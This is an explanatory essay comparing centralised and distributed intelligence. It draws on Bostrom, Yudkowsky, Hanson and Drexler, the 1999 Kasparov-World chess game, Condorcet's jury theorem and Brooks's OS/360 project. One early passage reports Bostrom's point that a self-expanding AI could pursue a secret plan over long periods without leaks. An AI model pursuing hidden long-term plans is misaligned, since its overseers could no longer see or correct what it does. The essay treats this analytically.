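# Centralised versus distributed intelligence: does a single mind avoid the organisational problems of large groups?

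## The argument for a single mind

In a centralised system, one mind holds the information relevant to a large task and makes the decisions. A distributed system divides the information and decisions among many minds, which then have to keep one another informed and coordinate their work. Companies, armies, scientific fields and national economies are all at least partly distributed.

Human groups achieve things that no individual could, but they waste a lot of effort. People sit in meetings, misread instructions, wait for approval, repeat each other's work and look after their own careers. A handful of writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a machine mind could escape most of this waste. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Wei Dai, who applied the idea to companies. If they are right, one machine could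 outperform a civilisation that has far more brainpower in total.

In this argument, a single mind is a system whose parts share one set of aims, can easily access the same information and act on one set of decisions. A collective is many separate minds, human or artificial, working together.

### The premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Groups gain from size. Their members can divide the work, specialise and catch each other's mistakes.
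2. The cost of coordinating a group grows faster than the group does. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people form 4,950.
3. Much of that cost comes from two sources: the members want different things, and they can only communicate through narrow channels such as speech and writing.
4. A single mind has neither problem.
5. So a single mind can keep growing, and keep gaining from growth, past the size at which a group stalls.

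Bostrom makes the part of the argument about aims, and Yudkowsky makes the part about channels. The two parts concern different losses and need different evidence. Coordination cost is the time, effort and accuracy that a system loses in making its separate parts act consistently. Agency cost is the loss that arises when someone acts for another person, has different aims from that person, and works partly out of sight. If a shop manager gives a job to an idle cousin, the owner's loss is an agency cost, and so is the fee for an auditor to catch the manager. If two people want exactly the same outcome and spend an hour explaining their plans to each other, that hour is a coordination cost but not an agency cost.

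Bostrom makes a version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that surpass human abilities, when he asks whether the leading AI project could widen its lead over its rivals. He notes that human organisations gain some advantages from size but lose part of them to bureaucracy, agency problems and the difficulty of keeping trade secrets. A project run by people would still have these problems. An AI system that managed its own expansion might have fewer of them, because its modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. It would also be better at pursuing a secret plan over a long period, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

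Bostrom claims only that an AI might avoid some of the drawbacks of scale, mostly agency costs. His point about loyal modules gives no reason to expect that they would need to explain less to each other. He also claims only that such a system is possible, and someone still has to build modules whose aims match and keep them matched as the system grows.

### Telepathic Einsteins

The part about communication comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which asks how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from better brains and how much from the ability to pass knowledge on. Humans have been to the Moon, but they also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk. If language explains most of the gap, a sceptic can argue that the gain came once, when humans began to communicate, and that a cleverer machine cannot repeat it.

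Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. A person who explains an idea conveys only part of it, and the listener has to rebuild the rest. Suppose people could transfer complete skills to each other and make thousands of copies of Einstein who read each other's thoughts. Compared with these "telepathic Einsteins", present-day humans might be 1% of the way over the threshold, with most of the gains still ahead.

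Yudkowsky then considers a counterargument. If a civilisation's success depends on how much thinking accumulates between its members, the step from no accumulation to 1% might multiply the results far more than the step from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share a little could then outperform a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly would still do worse than a hundred million who share a little. Once everyone could communicate at all, population size would matter more than better communication. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press arrived long after speech and writing and seems to have brought larger returns than either. He doesn't settle the matter, and he grants that raw records of growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time thresholds, but he finds it very hard to believe that so young a species has already passed all the important ones.

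The mechanism behind the thought experiment is more solid than the 1% figure, which is only an illustration. When two processors cannot copy their internal representations to each other, the receiver has to use computing power to reconstruct them. Human groups constantly have this problem. Each new scientist needs years of schooling to learn what others already know, and the players who together faced the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1999 could share a finished analysis with their teammates only in words.

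Yudkowsky thinks losses like these leave civilisation with far less brainpower to apply to a scientific problem than a naive count suggests. That count multiplies seven billion people by a hundred billion neurons each, a thousand connections per neuron and a hundred firings a second, which gives about 10²⁶ operations per second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, duplicate each other's learning and work inside bureaucracies that discard good ideas. He suspects that, once these losses are subtracted, a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete. He does not put a figure on each loss, so nobody can check the subtraction. Several of the losses also have nothing to do with coordination; sleep, for instance, would slow down a lone researcher just as much.

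The Einsteins are also an odd argument for a single mind, because there are thousands of them. The thought experiment supports better communication. Whether the communicating minds then count as one or many is a separate question, and Yudkowsky leaves room for both answers, since his term "agency" explicitly covers well-coordinated groups.

### Three things that "single" can mean

A single mind is defined as having shared aims, shared information and one place where decisions are made, but a system can have some of these features without the others.

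Suppose three couriers have thirty parcels to deliver across a town. They share their earnings equally, so they all want the same thing. But they have no phones, so two of them drive to the same street. They are a common-interest team, meaning a group whose members want exactly the same outcome but know different things.

People who share all their information can still have conflicting incentives. Suppose every courier in a group has a live map of all the parcels, vans and traffic jams, but each is paid by the parcel. They will compete for the easy addresses, and no one will deliver to the remote ones.

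Or take away the map, pay the couriers by the hour and let a dispatcher plan every route. All the decisions now come from one place. The couriers have no reason to hurry, and the dispatcher, who cannot see the roads, sends a van to a closed bridge. (The closed bridge is a miniature of the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, that the centre lacks what people on the spot know.)

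Paying couriers by the parcel makes them race, and paying them by the hour makes them dawdle, so both create agency costs. Couriers who pool their earnings avoid these costs but still waste petrol on duplicated trips. Bostrom's loyal modules have the same problem, because loyalty removes agency costs but doesn't prevent duplicated work. Yudkowsky's Einsteins have the map. To get all the benefits claimed in premise 4, a system needs the equivalent of the pooled earnings and the map, as well as a way to settle on one plan, and it has to keep all three as it grows.

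The argument depends in large part on whether it can do so. Yudkowsky describes a future, which he considers less likely, in which any sufficiently large machine intelligence runs short of internal bandwidth and has to split into pieces with their own local goals. His main answer is that this projects human habits onto machines. Evolution gave people selfish preferences for clear reasons, while insect colonies and whole brains, whose parts share a genetic interest, don't seem to have the same conflicts. This is a decent answer about goals, but it doesn't address bandwidth. Two pieces with identical goals and a slow connection between them will still act on different information, like the couriers without phones.

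### Work that has to happen in order

Some tasks resist extra workers for a reason unrelated to communication or loyalty. Their steps depend on each other, so one has to finish before the next can start. The serial fraction of a task is the share of it that workers cannot divide up for this reason. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence. If *s* is the serial fraction and *N* the number of workers, the most that the job can speed up is

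$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

Suppose a job would take one worker 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial work that can't be divided among workers. Ten workers finish it in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, about seven times as fast. A hundred workers need 5.95 hours, and a thousand need 5.1. The job never takes less than 5 hours, however many workers join, so the speed-up never exceeds 20 times.

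The law assumes that coordination takes no time. The argument for a single mind is that a more unified system would spend less time on coordination, and an example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every member of the team must spend three minutes with every other member, that this time adds to the length of the job, and that a more unified system cuts the three minutes to 18 seconds, a tenth as long. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

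| Workers | Hours, free coordination | Hours, 3 minutes per pair | Hours, 18 seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 44 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| 138 | 5.7 | 12.5 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 55.0 | 10.1 |

At three minutes per pair, the team is fastest with about 44 members, and each additional member slows it down. At 18 seconds, the best size rises to about 138. Premise 5 therefore holds in this model, since faster coordination lets a system grow larger before it stalls. But it still stalls, and coordinating ten times faster only cuts the job from 9.3 hours to 6.4. The five serial hours limit the unified system just as they limit the team.

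Faster parts can shorten those five hours, but more parts cannot. Yudkowsky explains this in terms of what he calls serial causal depth. Time, considered as an economic resource, is the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor, for example, before electricity was discovered. Human brains have little serial depth. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most a hundred or so steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part. Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence. If people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about 10¹⁴ operations in a day, though each is far simpler than a remark.

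Yudkowsky qualifies the argument from speed. An early AI might need so much hardware that it thinks slowly. Even a fast thinker may have to wait for things outside its control, as astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. On the other hand, most laboratories close at night, which suggests that tired researchers hold them up more than scarce instruments do. Overall, he thinks faster hardware probably won't be a key continuing driver of machine progress. Where speed does help, it isn't unique to a single mind, since ten thousand separate AIs on fast chips would also have it.

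Serial work also makes one of his pieces of evidence harder to interpret. Human science, in his view, scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and an extra decade seems to be worth much more than extra people. He gives several possible explanations. The problems may be getting harder at about the rate at which fields add staff. Discoveries may depend on earlier discoveries, so that extra people have little to do. Scientific institutions may also use their people badly. As he says, under either of the first two explanations, an AI that spread onto more hardware would do little better than human scientists working in parallel. A single mind would have a large advantage only if bad institutions are the cause. He leans towards that explanation, but adds that the sociology of science is not his field.

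### The case for collectives

Humans have achieved nearly all their most impressive feats in groups. No single person could build an airliner or run a hospital, and even a lone mathematician relies on centuries of other people's theorems. A defender of collectives can therefore reply that the only general intelligence that has transformed the world is a distributed one, despite its organisational problems.

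Experiments support part of this. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, collects comparisons between groups and individuals going back to the 1920s, and the groups mostly do better. In Shaw's experiment of 1932, teams of four did much better than individuals on reasoning problems, mainly because they found a solution more often. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that teams rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had spotted the fault. Having other people check an idea is an advantage, and it's not obvious that a mind without independent critics would keep it. Adding more people doesn't always help, though. When Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions in 1952, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did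 no better than pairs.

All these experiments compare a group with one person of similar ability. To test the conclusion of the argument for a single mind, psychologists would have to compare a group with one mind that has all the group's resources. They can't recruit such a subject, so the experiments support premise 1 but leave the conclusion open.

Some people go further and say that organisations are already superhuman intelligences. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this case and reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser said that organisations are not better than humans at everything humans do, and that they consist of brains that have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The post's author replied that an organisation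 needs only the skills that serve its goals, and that plenty of organisations own warehouses full of computers. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey made the stronger objection that share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive, because many outsiders had seen for years that the company was making a mistake. Such a company may be powerful, but its failure to correct a mistake that outsiders could see makes it hard to call superintelligent.

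The discussion under the LessWrong post also casts doubt on premise 2. One participant claimed that all distributed systems suffer from diminishing returns, since the overhead grows faster than the useful work. Another replied that much computing can be split into pieces that need hardly any communication with each other. In a well-designed database with *n* machines, total communication grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, which is only slightly faster than the number of machines and much slower than the number of possible pairs, which reaches 4,950 among a hundred people. How fast coordination overhead grows therefore depends on the task and the design of the group, so premise 2 is true of some collectives and nearly false of others.

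Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known opponent of Yudkowsky's position. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts and transcripts from their dispute, which began on their shared blog in 2008. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

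Hanson separates a system's architecture, its few most basic design features, from its content, the large body of specific knowledge and small tricks it has picked up. He believes that a system's abilities come mostly from its content. Useful content comes from many builders and users, it leaks, and common standards make it easier to share. If so, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly while no one project gets far ahead. He finds support for this in history. Growth rates have jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each time the main cause seems to have been a better way of spreading innovations. He also thinks that what set humans apart from chimpanzees was culture, which is a property of populations. Yudkowsky countered that a larger population is a poor substitute for more time or better minds. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in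 one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and that four chimpanzees together do not equal a human.

The two positions are partly compatible. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing mainly over which AI projects would get ahead, and even in a world with many projects, each could run a highly unified machine. Yudkowsky later found Hanson's picture more plausible because of the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, whose developers shared their improvements. Hanson relies on only three past jumps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to his later writing, quotes his expectation that the next transition will take roughly a decade and asks what rule of inference allows him to extend the trend.

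In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that advanced AI will be a unified agent. He describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design, while some coordinate others and some develop new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could do, including improving AI itself, without any one system holding all the goals and plans. His example of self-driving cars shows that the three meanings of "single" can be combined in different ways. A developer can centralise learning by training one driving system on the experience of an entire fleet, millions of miles a day, while each car still makes its own decisions on the road.

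*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large general-purpose systems that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. The report had given its critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task. If a hundred services all run on copies of one model, it is less clear whether they are a society of services or a single mind. Drexler has kept to his view. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* begins "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity" and observes that systems with many components have become the dominant kind. It also cites the space programme as a precedent, since people built spacecraft that reached the Moon although no individual understood the whole design and no unified agent controlled it.

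That example and Yudkowsky's both use the Moon landing but support opposite conclusions, one about how much a collective can do and the other about how much better it might have done. Deciding between them requires cases where the sources of loss can be separated. Kasparov's match and IBM's overdue OS/360 software project show what people lose to coordination even when they are broadly on the same side. Soviet planning centralised decisions but left aims and knowledge scattered. The parts of the human brain and of Spanner, Google's worldwide database, have no personal ambitions, so any remaining trouble must come from distance, delay or limited attention. Teams of AI agents, in controlled tests and in work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, show whether machine collectives have the same difficulties as human ones. The last two cases are imaginary. One is a company staffed entirely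 by copies of one AI, where conflicting aims should disappear if they ever do, and the other is a mind spread across planets and stars, where messages take years to arrive. In all nine cases, the test for premise 4 is how much of the loss remains once every part has the same aim.

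## Kasparov against the World, 1999

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game on Microsoft's MSN website against anyone who wanted to join the other side. Kasparov played White, made the first move on 21 June and then moved every 48 hours. In between, the "World Team" chose its reply by online vote, playing the most popular move even if it fell short of a majority. In its closing statement, Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries, although only about 5,000 voted on a typical move. On 22 October, after 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign, and Kasparov won.

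Nearly everyone on the World Team wanted to beat Kasparov, so agency costs should have been small. If thousands of people still played worse than one champion, conflicting aims can't be the main reason. Yudkowsky uses the game as evidence that human thinking scales badly with numbers. In *Kasparov versus the world*, the physicist Michael Nielsen draws nearly the opposite lesson.

### How the World chose its moves

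Microsoft appointed four coaches to help the World. They were between 14 and 19 years old, all among the best players of their age, and each could recommend a move. Danny King, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), wrote a commentary, and anyone could post analysis on a public forum. But Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves, while a core of 10 to 20 people did most of the serious unofficial analysis. Some of the other voters knew very little chess. On one move, according to Nielsen, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

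Irina Krush, a coach and the 15-year-old US women's champion, connected the analysts to the voters. She read the forum despite its insults, corresponded with grandmasters and published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the best replies and the reasons for rejecting each line. People could see which lines others had already refuted, so they stopped repeating each other's work. The tree also gave ordinary voters a detailed argument for her recommendation.

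Her influence began with move 10. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how she found a new queen move on an old pocket chess set during a tournament in Philadelphia. She checked it with her trainers, posted it on the forum and emailed it to another coach, Elisabeth Pähtz. The move won the vote narrowly, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". From then until move 50, the World played every move she recommended. Some of the votes were extremely close. At move 26, her choice won by 42.61% to 42.14%, with the other three coaches opposed.

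Kasparov found the game very hard. The English grandmaster Jon Speelman (1999), reporting in *Games* on a press conference held after 37 moves, wrote that Kasparov and his helpers had already spent more than 100 hours on it, and that Kasparov sensed an extremely strong and aggressive player directing the World. After the game, Kasparov said that he had put more energy into it than any other in his career. He said he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the game turned decisively in his favour only after move 51. He also claimed that his real opponent was SmartChess, the company that managed Krush. Krush rejected this because many other people had contributed to her recommendations.

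Nielsen agrees with Krush. No member of the World team was as strong as Kasparov, and the average member was far weaker, yet together they produced one of the strongest games ever played. He thinks Krush often made better recommendations than higher-rated players because she knew more of what everyone else had found.

One reader who commented on Nielsen's essay was less impressed, arguing that the average level of the voters is irrelevant if they follow good advice. Kasparov's usual advantages also shrink when each side has a day to think, since opponents can look up openings and move the pieces around on a board instead of calculating in their heads. The commenter would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters, analysing together at that pace, to beat Kasparov. On this view, the World's success came from a collective of perhaps twenty people, and their followers contributed little beyond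 votes.

### The last twelve moves

After 50 moves, each side had a king and a queen, and Kasparov had one pawn to the World's two. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, so Kasparov tried to advance his while the World tried to stop it with a series of checks. Computers have since shown that the position is a draw with perfect play.

At move 51 Krush and most of the forum wanted to put the king in the corner, but a pawn move that Pähtz had recommended won the vote by 39% to 34%. A forum member using the name Jose Unodos then claimed to have rigged the result by voting repeatedly under different email addresses. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later another member, Martin Sims, tried voting repeatedly. According to Richard Bean's *Chess Dispute*, he cast about 250 votes for a move that gave away the World's queen for nothing, and the move received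 about 5% of the total. If turnout was similar at move 51, the winning margin there was also about 250 votes, so one person could have changed the outcome, though nobody has proved that anyone did.

Krush lost the vote again at move 52. At move 58 an email delay kept her from seeing Kasparov's move before she went to bed, and she had school tests the next day. She sent her recommendation late, and Microsoft never posted it. The World then chose a queen move that the forum's analysts already knew would lose. In protest, forum members organised a vote to give away the queen at move 59. That move won 66% of the votes, but Microsoft threw out the result on the grounds of ballot stuffing, which it had earlier said was impossible.

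These disputes explain the anger at the end of the game better than they explain the loss. The World's moves 51 and 52 made its defence harder, but the position was still a theoretical draw. The decisive mistake came at move 54, when the World gave up a pawn on Krush's own recommendation. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw. By move 58, even Krush's preferred move was losing against perfect play. Kasparov would have had to find a very long win, though, and Marko and Haworth note that he did not find it in his first analysis after the game.

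Only two of these problems, ballot stuffing and the protest vote, came from conflicting aims, and the protest vote came after the game was lost. Better players could have prevented the mistake at move 54, which was a failure of skill and not of loyalty. The email failure was a communication problem, as was the gap between the forum members who knew a move was losing and the thousands of voters who didn't.

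### Yudkowsky's inference

Yudkowsky grants that the World played far better than its best individual members, but notes that it lost despite having far more synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so five thousand brains have about 5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounds up to 10¹⁸. The World had thousands of times as much brain tissue as Kasparov, but its brains were connected by speech and argument, while everything within his brain was well connected.

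He says the World gained little from having so many players because its members couldn't copy chess skill from one another, as AIs probably could, and could share their analysis only in words.

The game is weaker evidence than the comparison suggests, because Kasparov read the World's forum while playing. Yudkowsky added a footnote after learning this, saying that it weakens the evidence "substantially". Kasparov could see his opponents' plans and their worries about their own position, while they had no access to his thinking.

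Kasparov worked with two strong players, Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman, and with chess computers, so his side was not a single mind either. The World also used computers. If its effective strength was 10 to 20 serious analysts, they outnumbered Kasparov's team of three by between three and seven to one. His win is much less surprising at that ratio, especially since he was the best player in the world and his team could read the other side's notes.

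Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He admits that most of the voters weren't skilled enough to contribute, but replies that this kind of unfairness may be typical of civilisation's attempts to scale. Most people can't contribute to the frontier of physics either, because training them is slow and expensive. This is a reasonable point about training, but it has little to do with coordination, because coordinating perfectly with a grandmaster doesn't make a beginner more skilled.

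The Kasparov match was also only one game, and later games against World teams had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, checkmated a World team in 24 moves in 2024 (McShane, 2024). The following spring, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves. One of that team's five coaches said that its discussion became more organised as the game went on, as members began to identify tempting bad moves in advance and agree on replies before Carlsen had moved (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The team against Carlsen was about twice the size of the team against Anand, but the games differed in too many other ways to credit the draw to either size or organisation.

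### When a majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet explained how a crowd could be wiser than its members. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose *n* people vote, where *n* is odd, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

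Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%.

The same formula works against a group of people who are usually wrong. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more voters makes it worse. Many of the amateurs in Kasparov's game must have been wrong more often than right in the endgame, which confused even grandmasters. If all 101 voters instead copy an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the group is also right 70% of the time. But it can never do better than the adviser, and when Krush chose the wrong move at move 54, her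 followers chose it too.

Voters who copy an adviser are no longer independent. They have correlated errors, which are mistakes that several minds tend to make together, so that comparing their answers does not reveal them. Correlation can also arise without any copying, when a problem misleads everyone in the same way. Suppose three positions in four are ordinary, and each voter finds the right move in them 70% of the time. The fourth contains a trap, and each voter gets it right only 30% of the time. Every voter is still right 60% of the time on average. The majority is almost always right in the ordinary positions and almost always wrong in the traps, so it is right about 75% of the time, not 98%. A million voters would do no better. (AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.)

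A chess position usually has about thirty legal moves, which helps the crowd as long as its errors are scattered. Suppose that 1,000 of 5,000 voters follow sound analysis and the other 4,000 choose at random. Each of the thirty moves gets about 133 random votes, so the sound move wins with about 1,133. But if 1,200 of the 4,000 fall for the same blunder, the blunder wins. This nearly happened on move 5 to the team that played Carlsen, when 35% of its voters chose a natural-looking move that would have lost a piece. That move came within 700 votes of winning.

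Krush's tree protected the World against this by showing voters why the tempting moves failed. But the organisers discouraged the coaches from consulting each other after move 10. Condorcet's theorem seems to call for independent advice, but four coaches who recommend four different moves can split the informed vote. Marko and Haworth list the coaches' excessive independence among the things that went wrong.

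### Consistent voters, inconsistent team

Condorcet's theorem covers one question at a time. A chess plan requires answers to several connected questions, and the majority's answers can contradict each other even if every voter reasons perfectly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

Suppose three teammates are considering whether to sacrifice a pawn. They agree that they should do it only if they would lose the pawn anyway and losing it would free their queen to give useful checks.

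| | Would we lose the pawn anyway? | Would the queen get useful checks? | Should we sacrifice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the sacrifice, agrees that they are sufficient and still votes against the sacrifice.

In a game, the team has to act on these answers one move at a time. On Monday it votes that the pawn is doomed and stops defending it. On Wednesday it votes that the queen will get useful checks and moves her into place. On Friday it votes against the sacrifice that both moves were preparing. Playing alone, Ana would have completed the plan, and Ben and Chloe would never have started it. The team wastes two moves on preparation, although everyone wanted to win and nobody misunderstood anything.

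List and Pettit proved that better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of individual opinions, count everyone equally, and decide each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. For connected questions like these, no such procedure always gives complete and consistent answers. A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow from them, or it can give some people more say than others. The World informally gave Krush more say by following her recommendations for forty moves, and these came from a single connected analysis.

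Once the World stopped following Krush, its moves fitted together less well. At move 51 it advanced a pawn. At move 52 Krush wanted to move the king to c1 and had prepared a defence that sacrificed the pawn. The voters chose b2, a neighbouring square, because two coaches hoped the king could protect the pawn as it advanced. Kasparov's next check drove the king into the corner. At move 54 Krush recommended the pawn sacrifice from her defence, and this time the voters agreed. The World had now combined the king move from one plan with the sacrifice from another. Computer analysis after the game found that the sacrifice draws with the king on c1 but loses with the king in the corner.

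This isn't a strict case of the discursive dilemma, because the voters recorded only their moves, not their reasons. Krush also knew where the king was when she recommended the sacrifice, so a lone player could have made the same mistake. But a lone player who believed in the defence with the king on c1 would already have put the king there.

### Diversity against ability

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page offer a more hopeful account of large groups. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), they simulated problem solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had a fixed rule, such as "look 3, then 7, then 11 places ahead", and moved whenever it found a higher value. When one got stuck, the next took over from the same place. Working together, ten solvers picked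 at random reached an average value of about 94.5 out of 100, while the ten that did best alone reached about 92.6. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial because its assumptions leave little to prove. It draws the "best" team from a pool so large that it contains many copies of the top solver, so the team is that one solver repeated and gets stuck wherever that solver does. The theorem also assumes that for every imperfect solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it, so a large enough random team always finds the best solution. Thompson also argued that the simulation demonstrates the value of randomness, which computer scientists already use in search methods,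 and is not evidence about diverse groups of people.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that teams chosen for their diversity do even better in the model than random ones. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the problem. The team of the best solvers won when they made the values less random, so that neighbouring places had similar values and a rule that worked well in one part of the circle also worked well elsewhere.

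Much of chess resembles this smoother kind of problem, because a player who is good in one position is usually good in similar ones. So the World did well to listen to its strongest analysts and ignore the people who voted for illegal moves. The endgame was far more jagged. The team's analysts found positions that were drawn with both of the World's pawns on the board, lost with only one of them, and drawn again with neither. General skill is a less reliable guide in such positions, and a second opinion is more useful.

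The game complicates Yudkowsky's point about copying. If the World's members could have copied Krush's skill, the team would surely have played better at moves 51, 52 and 58. But 5,000 copies of Krush, each with the same analysis, would probably all have voted for her losing choice at move 54. The drawing move came from Bacrot, who was working separately.

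## IBM's OS/360: adding people to a late project

In 1964 Fred Brooks became manager of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new System/360 computers. An operating system runs a computer's other programs and shares out its memory and disks among them. Brooks had already managed the development of the System/360 hardware, and he found the software much harder. He left IBM in 1965 and later tried to explain why the software had been so much harder in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975).

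OS/360 was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and ran poorly until several releases after the first. Brooks thinks the work probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people on the project at its peak, including writers, secretaries and machine operators. That total averages 1,250 people over four years, so if it is right, the peak was well above 1,000. Customers still used the system widely, and Brooks called the effort "phenomenally successful" despite "some stupid blunders" (remarks reproduced on the blog Wordyard, 2006).

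One blunder was Brooks's choice of who would write the specifications, the exact description of what the system would do for its users. The manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program, the core of the system, had 150 people who would otherwise be idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks chose the larger team, which finished three months late, taking as long as the ten had asked for, and produced worse specifications. He estimates that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging. This account is one manager's memory of one decision, and the ten might also have finished late.

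### Why extra people can slow a project

Brooks's law is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks calls it an outrageous oversimplification, but he works through an example to show how adding people could delay a project further.

Three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, where a person-month is the work one person does in a month. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain, with two months left to do it. Finishing on time would therefore take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three.

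The newcomers don't know the project, so one of the three spends the third month training them. Only two people do the planned work that month, which leaves seven person-months of work. The manager also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and adds testing when the parts are combined. Five people can't do all that in the one remaining month, and Brooks concludes that they will finish as late as if nobody had joined.

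His conclusion depends on how much extra work the newcomers create, which he doesn't estimate. The original three would have finished at the end of the fifth month. Five trained people could do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish more than two weeks earlier. The newcomers would still speed up the project unless redividing the work and the extra testing took at least three person-months, and they would delay it only if these took more than three.

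Training is the part of this loss that a machine could most easily avoid. If the two newcomers were copies of workers who already knew the job, as Yudkowsky imagines for AIs, nobody would need to teach them. But if dividing the job again still took three person-months, the team would finish after 4.4 months. Copying would remove more than half of the one-month delay, and the rest of the delay would come from dividing the work again after it had started.

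The cost of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, but the cost of conversation can grow faster. Each of *n* people could talk to *n* − 1 others, and each conversation involves two people, so the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A group of 100 people is ten times as large as a group of ten but has 110 times as many pairs, 4,950 instead of 45.

To see how this could stop a group from growing, suppose that each extra colleague costs everyone 1% of their time. The group then does the work of

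$$W = n\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{100}\right)$$

people who have no one to talk to. In a group of 50, each person loses 49% of their time, and together they do the work of 25.5. In a group of 100, each loses 99%, and together they do the work of one. With 101 people, no work gets done at all.

As in the earlier example with Amdahl's law, cheaper coordination only raises the limit. At 0.1% per colleague, the group would still grind to a halt at 1,001 people. The limit comes from the assumption that everyone has to deal with everyone else, however large the group becomes. Suppose instead that the cost stays at 1% but each person deals with only ten colleagues. Everyone loses 10% of their time, so 100 people do the work of 90, a thousand do the work of 900, and there is no best size. In this model, reducing the number of people who need to talk achieves more than helping them talk faster. (Companies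 usually do it with layers of management, which bring losses of their own.)

### A design from one mind

Brooks's remedy was to put fewer people in charge of the design. He argues that the most important quality of a system is conceptual integrity, meaning that all its parts reflect the same design ideas. He says designers should leave out even a good feature if it doesn't fit. He admires Reims Cathedral, where eight generations of builders kept to one plan, while builders elsewhere tried to improve on their predecessors and produced a jumble of styles. He concludes that a design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds".

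Brooks's argument for having few designers is the closest engineering comes to a case for a single mind. He wants few designers for the sake of consistency, and he says that fresh ideas often come from the people who build or use a system. About ten people contributed ideas to the manual that defined the System/360 hardware, but only two wrote it, so that the many details too small to debate would be settled consistently. The World chess team had no such safeguard, and it combined a king move from one plan with a pawn sacrifice from another.

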